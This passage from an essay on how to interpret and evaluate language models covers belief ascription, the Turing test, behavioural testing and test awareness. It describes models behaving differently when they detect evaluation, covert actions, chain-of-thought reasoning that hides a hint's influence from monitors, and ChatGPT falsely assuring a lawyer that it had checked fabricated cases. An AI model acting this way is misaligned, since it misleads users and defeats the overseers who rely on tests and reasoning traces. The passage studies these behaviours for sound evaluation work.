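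Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend the more modest view that the widespread habit of ascribing mental states to models is some evidence that the ascriptions are correct, though other evidence could outweigh it. They limit this claim to mental states that don't require much of the thing that has them. On one account, for example, having a belief only requires an internal state that represents something as true and plays roughly the role that beliefs play in reasoning and action. Grzankowski and colleagues think such a state would be a real mental state even if it lacked much of what accompanies human belief, such as the discomfort people feel when they turn out to be wrong. They are much more cautious about consciousness, which probably requires more.

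Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is warier of the vocabulary. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, cite his point that a chatbot's side of a conversation can make us feel that we are in the presence of someone like ourselves. In a 2023 paper, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They used the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot can play the first part convincingly. But if the user gives up and asks for the answer, and then has the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. It had never settled on one. (A current model that writes out its reasoning first could settle on an object at the start, so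 this isn't true of every system.)

A user who says that the chatbot "is thinking of an object" will predict most of the game correctly. Her description fails only when she rewinds the conversation, which she couldn't do with a person. That makes the mistake easy to miss, and it is one reason to test such descriptions in unusual circumstances before relying on them in new ones.

### What a debunking argument has to know

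Cappelen and Dever find a "just an X" fallacy in the common argument that a language model can't believe or understand anything because it only predicts the next word or only multiplies matrices. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* dyed cotton and linen and therefore worthless. To be valid, the argument needs the further premise that next-word prediction fully explains everything a model does, with no need to mention beliefs. Cappelen and Dever point out that nobody knows how to show this.

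Grzankowski and colleagues set out two conditions for an argument of this kind. Accepting the mechanical explanation must mean giving up the mental one, and the mechanical explanation must also be the better of the two.

The two explanations probably do not compete. Most people accept that a person's neurons and her reasons can both explain why she crossed the road. Next-word prediction also covers many different tasks, and being able to reason helps with some of them, such as predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

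The mechanical explanation is simpler because it mentions no mental states. But Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is consistent with any output, so it doesn't predict any particular one. If someone says a model passed the test about Sally's marble because it can represent other people's beliefs, they should expect it to pass other tests of the same ability.

That commitment can turn out to be wrong. In 2023 Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, stories about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly replied that someone who reads the label will think the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same reply, even though anyone could now see the popcorn. The mental explanation was more informative than the mechanical one, but it was misleading for that model.

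A second way to dismiss a model's apparent abilities is to collect its failures. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would start to wonder whether she had memorised the answers. They accept this kind of reasoning in principle but think people apply it to models too quickly. For example, some models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but this looks more like a problem with their input than with their reasoning, since the software may have given them the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters.

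Another of their examples is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the user changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. Humans make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two" without noticing that the question should have said Noah.

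These are good reasons not to conclude that a model can't reason at all, but they don't help a user predict when its reasoning will fail. A person who understood the altered riddle would not normally say that the dead mother is operating, so a user who credited the model with a person's understanding would have made the wrong prediction. Reliance depends mainly on whether ascribing beliefs to a model gives accurate predictions, which is a separate question from whether it has them.

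Debunking arguments also conflict with arguments from opacity. Cappelen and Dever quote the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that opening up the black box reveals that ChatGPT runs on pattern-matching. If that settles how ChatGPT works, the system isn't very opaque. Someone can't consistently hold both that nobody knows how a model arrives at its answers and that we know it arrives at them without understanding anything.

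Developers do know the training objective, but it doesn't determine which procedure the system learns. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers the way one adds hours on a clock. The objective stayed the same throughout. At first the network memorised the examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After much more training, it had learned a general method and did well on both.

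Knowing how a model was trained can still justify a weaker conclusion. Mill wouldn't have needed to know what was going on in the puppet's head to see that its movements had stopped being evidence. Similarly, anyone who knows that a model was trained on human conversation has a reason not to treat its humanlike conversation as proof of a humanlike mind, even if she doesn't know what the training produced. So Babic and Wilson can consistently appeal both to how models are made and to their opacity, because they conclude only that we can't tell whether AI systems are conscious. To conclude that a model definitely has no beliefs, one would need to know more about its workings than the argument from opacity allows.

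### Trusting a speaker who believes nothing

Pritchard goes further. He argues that generative AI isn't the kind of thing we can trust as we trust a person, because a trustworthy informant has to believe what she tells us. A liar doesn't, and she has betrayed us even if what she said happens to be true.

Pritchard also uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution. She teaches it accurately and well because it is her job, but she doesn't believe it. Pritchard thinks that a pupil who had given up creationist beliefs because of her lessons would feel betrayed when he found out. Generative AI differs from both the liar and the teacher because, on his view, it can't believe or disbelieve anything. He compares it to a thermometer. Someone who trusts a thermometer as she would trust a friend has misunderstood what a thermometer is, rather than chosen an untrustworthy friend.

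Pritchard denies that generative AI has beliefs because, he says, it mimics human thought without understanding the language it produces. He thinks this becomes clear once we appreciate how it generates its outputs. Grzankowski and colleagues dispute this kind of claim to know how models work. If models have even the undemanding beliefs that Grzankowski and colleagues describe, and if their answers usually express those beliefs, then models might meet Pritchard's condition. But he presents it as a minimum, and trust may require more, such as goodwill or being answerable for what one says.

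Even if Pritchard is right about all this, his own examples show that it doesn't rule out reliance. He says the creationist's pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. They have good reason to, because what she teaches matches what biologists have established and her job requires her to keep it that way. He also imagines a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The adviser's clients shouldn't trust him, but they can rely on the tax returns he prepares. In both cases, something other than the speaker's sincerity keeps the information accurate. So Pritchard's objection to relying on generative AI must rest on his separate argument that its answers are unsafe.

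### When the usual signs of competence fail

People seldom know much about a speaker's reliability, so they rely on signs of it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews several methods people use to judge what they read online and argues that most of them fail with chatbots.

A reader who knows little physics can often tell whether an author writes like a physicist. This is useful evidence about a person, because people who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics on the way, but a language model can learn the style without the physics. Detail is also weaker evidence from a model. A person who gives the date, court and page number of a legal decision has normally looked it up, since inventing them would take effort and risk embarrassment, whereas a model can produce a precise reference as easily as a vague one.

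People also signal how sure they are with phrases like "I think" or "definitely", and a listener who knows them learns how much weight to give each phrase. Magnus argues that a chatbot's use of such phrases varies independently of whether its claims are well founded. Developers can also adjust a model's manner directly. Babic and Wilson mention that testers of OpenAI's o3 model found a "yap score", a setting that kept it from being too wordy, since users tend to distrust a model that rambles. Users may take the model's concise answers as a sign that it knows the subject, even though the setting made them concise.

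Other impressions come from the interface. Heersmink and colleagues observe that a chatbot can seem to be thinking when it pauses before replying, and that words appearing one after another can give the impression that someone is typing. They also note that people tend to trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. The impression of thinking isn't always wrong, since models that work through intermediate steps do perform extra computation during the pause, but the pause doesn't show that the computation went well.

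A more careful reader might ask a few questions that she knows the answers to, and trust the source on the rest if it gets those right. Magnus tried this with ChatGPT in 2023. When he asked about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a name that appears in only a handful of papers, it replied that it had no information. But when he first asked about a better-known argument related to the thesis, it could answer fairly well, and would then invent an account of the thesis. In one version it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, getting only James right. Someone who had checked only the answer about the better-known argument would have been falsely reassured.

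Magnus explains that this method works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. With a language model, it may not be much of a coincidence. If few people have written about a subject, the reader is less likely to know about it, and the model has had less to learn from. The questions she can check will therefore tend to be ones the model answers well.

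Magnus's examples are from 2023, and some signs have become more informative since then. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, for instance, the fact that Gemini 4 Carbon answered a question rather than declining was good evidence that its answer was correct. For Claude Fable 5.1, it was weaker evidence. A user can't learn this difference by reading one answer from each model. She needs test results for each, whereas with people she can apply some of what she has learned from one speaker to the next.

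The best-known case of misplaced trust in such signs also dates from 2023. A lawyer in New York used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it supplied court decisions that didn't exist, with quotations and citations. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases. A judge later fined him and another lawyer $5,000.

If a junior colleague had given that assurance, it would have been fairly sensible to believe him. Either he had looked the cases up or he was lying, and few people would tell a lie that a judge could expose in minutes. This kind of folk psychology usually works, but ChatGPT hadn't looked anything up and had no career to protect.

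The lawyer could have avoided the mistake by knowing that ChatGPT had no access to legal databases at the time, without understanding the model's learned computations. Many assistants can now search for sources, and their software can record each search, so users can look at the record instead of asking the model whether it has checked something.

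## Can behaviour show how a system works inside?

The New York lawyer wrongly took ChatGPT's assurance as a sign that it had searched a database. Like him, most users can usually observe only a system's outputs. Good behaviour on a test never proves how a system works, as the two tiny networks showed, but it can be strong evidence. Psychologists learned a great deal about memory and perception by watching what people and animals do, without looking inside their heads.

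If the manager can tell from her advisers' answers which procedures they use, she can estimate how well each adviser will do on kinds of question that nobody has tried.

### Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If she can't, the machine passes. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

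In 2025, about 75 years after Alan Turing proposed his test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute versions of it with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When the model was told to play a particular sort of person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, fooled them 23% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates several views of what passing the test shows. The strongest is that it is logically impossible to pass without being intelligent, in the sense of being able to think at all. A more modest view is that passing is good evidence of intelligence, though further facts could overturn that evidence. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, reads Turing's proposal as a decision about which evidence counts. If only behaviour counts, a system that works out its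 answers is no different from one that looks them up.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a machine of the second kind against the bold claim. His target was the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The argument runs:

1. A person can type only so many different things in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
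2. A large team could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When she answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
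4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet all it does is match strings of letters. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the system produces its replies.

Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. To support the fourth step, Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, his play no longer suggests that he is a genius, and Block thinks the same is true of a machine that repeats what its programmers thought of. Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they turned out to process information very differently from humans.

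The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to store. If a conversation had only ten options at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considers a larger estimate, in which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and therefore 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences. Storing a single reply to each remark would save space, because only the interrogator's 50 sentences would vary, but the list would still contain 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

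Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and moving information. He gives the answer as a few seconds at most in a blog post about the paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

Block had already replied that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition even if nobody could ever build it. That seems right, but the modest claim still holds, since evidence can be good without being conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes too far for short tests when it suggests that, because physics rules Blockhead out, we would be fully justified in concluding that anything that passes is intelligent. Ruling out a complete table does not rule out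 every other unintelligent method, and Block himself proposed a hybrid that combines a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent, so the example supports a kind of behaviourism. The programmers did fix every reply in advance, so the machine can't comment on this morning's news or on the interrogator's cough. Block replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. He also imagines a robot that could respond to the cough because it stores a response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. If that robot is conceivable, behaviour alone would not distinguish it from a person during the period its stored responses cover.

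McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is as stupid as Block says. If scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, someone could run it in advance on everything an interrogator might type and save the results in a table. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the program, like those programmers make when they store an answer to avoid calculating it again. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, we can't just assume that the table has none.

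People who only want correct answers don't have to settle this. They used printed tables of logarithms for more than three centuries without supposing that the tables could think. But they did need to know that they were using a table, because it covered only the logarithms printed in it, whereas a person who can calculate logarithms can find others. For the same reason, the manager would want to know if an adviser's answers came from memorised cases.

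### Sums nobody has stored

Block showed that a system's behaviour doesn't logically guarantee any particular inner workings. But behaviour can still be decisive evidence about which workings are likely.

A system can be tested on 100 pairs of ten-digit numbers, chosen at random, to see whether it adds them correctly. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers and therefore about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been a complete sum, the training text would have included only about one pair in five million, and the chance that it contained any of the 100 test pairs would be roughly 1 in 54,000. A system that gets all 100 right is therefore not recalling stored sums and must be using a method that works for pairs that were not in its training text.

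This reasoning requires only test items that nobody could have predicted and a rough idea of how much the system could have stored, so it works without access to the weights.

However, the result doesn't show which procedure the system uses. It might add the digits from right to left and carry, as children learn to do. It might split the numbers into blocks of two or three digits and recall the sum of each pair of blocks. It might convert the numbers to binary first, or pass them to a calculator program. All these methods give the same answers when carried out correctly. When researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models adds small numbers, they found that it didn't use the schoolbook method, though that is a natural guess because people use it.

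Mistakes can show which procedure someone is using when correct answers would fit several. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied children's errors in subtraction and found that many followed a rule. A child who answers 25 to 52 − 37 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, she should answer 45 to 81 − 46, although the correct answer is 35. A teacher who sees her do this on several new problems has good evidence of the procedure in her head and can predict which problems she will get right.

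Response times can also help show how a system works. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If a lookup table produced both answers equally fast, the difference would be detectable, so its programmers would have to store a convincing delay with each reply. Response times are less informative about a language model, which does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token however hard the problem is. The amount of reasoning it writes out may vary with difficulty, but that is a different kind of evidence.

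Another way to probe a procedure is to change the rules slightly. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 27 + 62 is 100. Anyone who understands carrying can learn to add this way with some care. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 two-digit sums in several bases. It was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Whatever it was doing depended heavily on the familiar notation, though it wasn't necessarily reciting the base-10 answers.

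### Ants on stilts

People who study animals and infants can't ask their subjects how they do things, so they have become good at designing tests that distinguish between explanations.

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they didn't know the answers, and Hans nearly always failed. He had been watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number. More tests by people who knew the answers would only have strengthened the belief that he could do arithmetic.

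Desert ants walk home in a straight line after wandering in search of food. They might judge the distance by time, effort, the passing scenery or the number of steps they take. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let ants walk 10 metres from their nest to some food, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and shortened others'. On the way back, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before they started looking for the nest, and the ants with shortened legs walked less than 6. An animal that measures distance in steps would make these errors, so the experiment showed how the ants measure distance without anyone looking inside their brains.

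A third approach is to test whether learning carries over to new cases. In the 1960s Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs that had people in them. The birds also sorted photographs they had never seen, so memory for individual pictures couldn't fully explain their performance, even though later work found that pigeons can remember hundreds of arbitrary pictures. They may still have been responding to some feature that usually accompanies people, such as patches of skin colour. A further test could vary that feature.

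Researchers need a similar series of tests to study infants. Karen Wynn reported in 1992 that five-month-olds look longer, as if surprised, when one doll joins another behind a screen and the screen then drops to show only one. The infants may have been keeping track of the number of dolls, or just expecting to see something in a particular place. Étienne Koechlin and colleagues put the objects on a rotating tray to make their positions unpredictable, and infants still looked longer at the wrong number. This made the explanation based on location less likely, but didn't prove that infants were keeping track of number.

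Konigsberg compares the way people evaluate AI today with psychology before the late 1950s, when many researchers refused to discuss anything but observable behaviour. He thinks AI researchers should start asking about internal processes, as psychologists did, while still using behavioural evidence. The comparison is helpful, but much of what psychologists later learned about internal processes came from behaviour. In 1966, for instance, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. For each extra digit in memory, they took about 38 milliseconds longer to answer, which suggested that they checked the digits one at a time.

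James Townsend later showed that a process that checks all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can also produce these times. Well-chosen behavioural tests rule out some mechanisms, but usually more than one remains.

### Stories with the details changed

Researchers have used the same methods on language models. Ullman, for example, altered a test item by making the popcorn bag transparent, and GPT-3.5's mistake suggested that its earlier success hadn't come from tracking what people could see.

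Michal Kosinski built such alterations into his test. For a study published in 2024, he wrote 40 false-belief tasks, in which a character is misled by a label or misses something being moved. Each task came with three similar stories in which the character isn't misled, for example because she looks inside the bag. He also reversed all four stories, for example by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly, two for each of the eight stories. A model that always went by the label would fail, and one that guessed between two options on each question would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

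GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and older models solved none. Guessing or the simplest kind of memorisation can't easily explain the result, but several other explanations could, including that GPT-4 had picked up more complicated patterns in how people write about labels and containers.

Yuling Gu and colleagues then tested whether models use what they appear to know about beliefs. In one of their stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has mould inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o answered about 96% of questions like "Is Mary aware of the mould?" correctly. On questions like whether Mary would pay or report the mould, its accuracy was 49.5%. Reminding it of its answer about her awareness and prompting it to reason about mental states raised this to 93.5%. So GPT-4o could work out what Mary believed but often didn't use this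 to predict what she would do, which would be very odd in a person. OpenAI has since replaced this model, and the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern is still a useful warning, because a user who had asked only the first question would have expected success on the second.

In 2025 Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman reviewed this research and asked why it had not led to agreement. They argue that this is largely because researchers haven't decided whether they expect models to match people's behaviour or the computations that produce it. They add that many tests also measure something else, such as the ability to follow a complicated story. A model may therefore fail an altered story because it misread the story, and its failure can mislead researchers just as Clever Hans's successes misled his questioners.

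Centaur shows why matching human behaviour needs to be distinguished from matching the mechanism behind it. Its developers further trained a version of Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in such experiments well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reply in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a good match is unsurprising in a system trained to reproduce human choices, whatever its mechanism.

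Psychologists designed a game called the two-step task, which uses people's choices to reveal how they decide. In one version, a player chooses between two rockets. The first usually flies to a red planet and the second usually to a purple one, but sometimes they swap destinations. Suppose she takes the first rocket, lands on the purple planet by chance and wins treasure. If she repeats whatever choice was just rewarded, she will take the first rocket again, but if she uses her knowledge of the routes, she will switch to the second, since it is more likely to take her back to purple.

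Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, given only information about the structure of the task, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. In some comparisons the difference wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that a good match isn't evidence of human-like mechanisms. That conclusion is too strong if it means we can learn nothing from choices in the game, since the game separates the two strategies. But many mechanisms can carry out each strategy, so matching people's choices doesn't show that a model uses the human one.

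### When the system knows it is a test

All these methods assume that the subject behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A restaurant owner who knows when the inspector is coming can scrub the kitchen the night before. The inspector's visit then doesn't help her tell whether the kitchen is clean the rest of the year, because she would find it clean either way.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have passed further laboratory tests of the same kind.

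Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem about *non-identifiability*, which means that the available data can't determine which of several hypotheses is true. The hypotheses here are about how a system is disposed to behave in every situation. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
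2. The candidate hypotheses include some on which the system responds to cues that go along with being tested, such as a particular style of prompt.
3. At least two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any test record depends on what the tester sends, which cues are present and how likely the system is to give each reply. All of these are the same under both hypotheses, so every possible record is equally probable under both.

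The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption. If two hypotheses predict the same test results, those results can't distinguish between them, whether or not the system responds to cues. The same is true of the two tiny networks, a job applicant on probation, and a loaf of bread that might poison people only on Thursdays. Cues add a realistic way for such a hidden difference to arise. The theorem doesn't specify how probable each hypothesis was before testing, and people don't worry about the bread because nothing we know about bread makes that hypothesis plausible.

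Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while the other does so only when it detects plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

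He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described ordinary use. It chose the right label every time on new questions, as long as the instructions kept their original wording. When he reworded them in 2,880 trials, the model gave neither label in about two-thirds of the trials and gave the "ordinary use" label only once. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, and he claims no more than that. A tester could easily have caught this one, since rewording the instructions revealed that it depended on their wording.

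A model can respond to signs of a test without any intention to deceive. For example, one trained on thousands of tidy exam questions may do worse on a rambling email. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility and distinguishes it from a system that pursues different aims when nobody is testing it. The manager should worry about both, because in either case the model will be less accurate in use than it was in the test.

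There is a more encouraging result in the same paper. A system can treat tests and ordinary use differently only to the extent that it can tell them apart. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of response, and I is the amount of information that the system's inputs carry about which setting it is in, then

V ≤ √(2I)

When the inputs reveal the setting completely, I is about 0.69 and the formula puts no limit on the difference. When I is 0.005, no kind of response can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. Ten points would still be far too much if the response were disastrous, so the tests have to be very realistic for the formula to be very reassuring. But testers can work on lowering I by making the tests more realistic.

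### Can current models tell?

AI models can, to some extent, tell when they are being tested. In spring 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92, so many of the tests must have looked artificial. Newer models may well do better.

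Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of *covert actions*, such as secretly withholding information that the user needs. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult rules against covert actions before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

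The researchers also read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting, and found that it mentioned the possibility of a test more often after the training. They then intervened on the reasoning to see whether this affected the models' behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it treated the situation as real. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the fall in covert actions after the training came from models getting better at noticing tests.

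This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and watched the effect. But we can't infer from it how large the fall would be in ordinary use. The measurement also depends on what the models wrote, and a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### What a hundred clean tests are worth

How much should a good test record reassure someone who suspects that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test? Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that her model is like this and a 90% chance that it always behaves well. The model then passes all 100 of its tests.

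If the suspect kind of system always recognises a test, it would also have passed all 100. The result was equally likely under both hypotheses, so her suspicion should stay at 10%, however many more tests the system passes.

Now suppose that it fails to recognise 5% of tests, and that it misbehaves whenever this happens. Its chance of getting through one test is 0.95, and its chance of getting through 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she has such a system is now

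(0.1 × 0.0059) ÷ (0.1 × 0.0059 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07%. A small flaw in the system's ability to spot tests has turned worthless evidence into very good evidence. The answer depends on how often the suspect system would give itself away:

| Chance that it gives itself away in any one test | Suspicion after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 0.07% |

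The second row could describe a system that fails to detect 5% of tests and misbehaves in only one in fifty of those. If the system had a 1% chance of misbehaving in each test, the manager would need 469 clean tests to bring her suspicion below 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch the system. If all 100 tests use the same template, the system may recognise either all of them or none. With a 5% chance that it recognises none, 100 clean tests provide no more evidence than one, and the manager's suspicion falls only to 9.5%. In this case, varied tests provide much more evidence than repeated ones, even when the repeated ones cost little to run.

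Restaurant inspectors deal with the same difficulty by arriving unannounced. They can also look for problems that can't be fixed overnight, such as old grease in the ventilation ducts, or find out how many customers have fallen ill. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating without reading the software, by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Some researchers may prefer to look inside a language model for the equivalent of that software, but they will have to check what they find against the model's behaviour.

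The manager's evidence may be stronger than she thinks, because her 1,000 questions came from the firm's everyday work. If the model answered them in the ordinary course of business and someone checked the answers afterwards, nothing marked them as a test, so a model that is careful only when tested would have had no cue to be careful. The same 980 correct answers are weaker evidence of how it will handle tomorrow's email if someone pasted the questions in as a numbered quiz.

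## Can a system explain its own workings?

The manager could also ask the model how it reached an answer, as she would ask a colleague whose decision puzzled her. The model will usually reply in clear and sensible prose, but she learns about its workings from the reply only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the output. An explanation can also be merely plausible, giving reasons that would have supported the answer but played no part in producing it.

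People also often give merely plausible explanations, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. A few unfaithful explanations wouldn't distinguish models from people, so it matters how often and when models give them.

### Planting a hint

It is hard to check an explanation against workings that nobody understands. But an experimenter who influences the answer knows at least one of its causes, as Maier did when he set the cord swinging. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this method to language models. They biased the prompt, for example by adding an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The bias affected the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention it.

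Later researchers usually run the test like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning credits the hint.

The score, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines formally, is

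switched answers that credit the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changes 100 answers out of 500 and the reasoning mentions the hint's effect in 30 of those 100, the score is 30%. The other 400 answers don't count, because reasoning that leaves out the hint may be accurate for them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so users can't take length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

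Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In those cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody and 35.5% for the kind acknowledged least often.

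These percentages are imprecise because someone has to decide whether a passage credits the hint or only mentions it. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, but a fifty-point gap is hard to attribute to classification alone. Models also sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. If 10 of 100 switches would have happened without the hint, a perfectly faithful model would credit the hint only in the other 90 and score 90%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

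Most users read the final answer and not the chain of thought. Young's keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that acknowledgement hardly ever appears in the answer alone. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns about fewer of the influences on it.

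### When the model needs to write it down

A model can follow a hint that states the answer without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. But a hint can also be a calculation, such as the remainder when 37 × 14 is divided by 4, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. The model has to work this out to find that the hint points to C. If it can't do that internally, it has to write out the steps, and anyone reading them will see that it is following the hint.

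Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that chains of thought tend to be faithful in such cases. The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), compares hints that state the answer with hints that require computation, and reports that the earlier result holds across eleven models. For hints that require computation, another model judges whether the reasoning performs the computation or just states an answer letter.

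This suggests treating a chain of thought as scratch paper. A person's rough work shows what she couldn't keep in her head, but she didn't write it to inform anyone, and it may leave out what she found easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal along these lines and a finding that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled. Those later steps may appear to lead to the answer without having contributed to it.

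The protection also weakens as models learn to do more without writing. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the trend to continue as models become more intelligent.

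### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest case of a model misdescribing its workings is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the calculation in this model, one of the company's smaller ones, and describes two paths that run side by side when it answers in one word.

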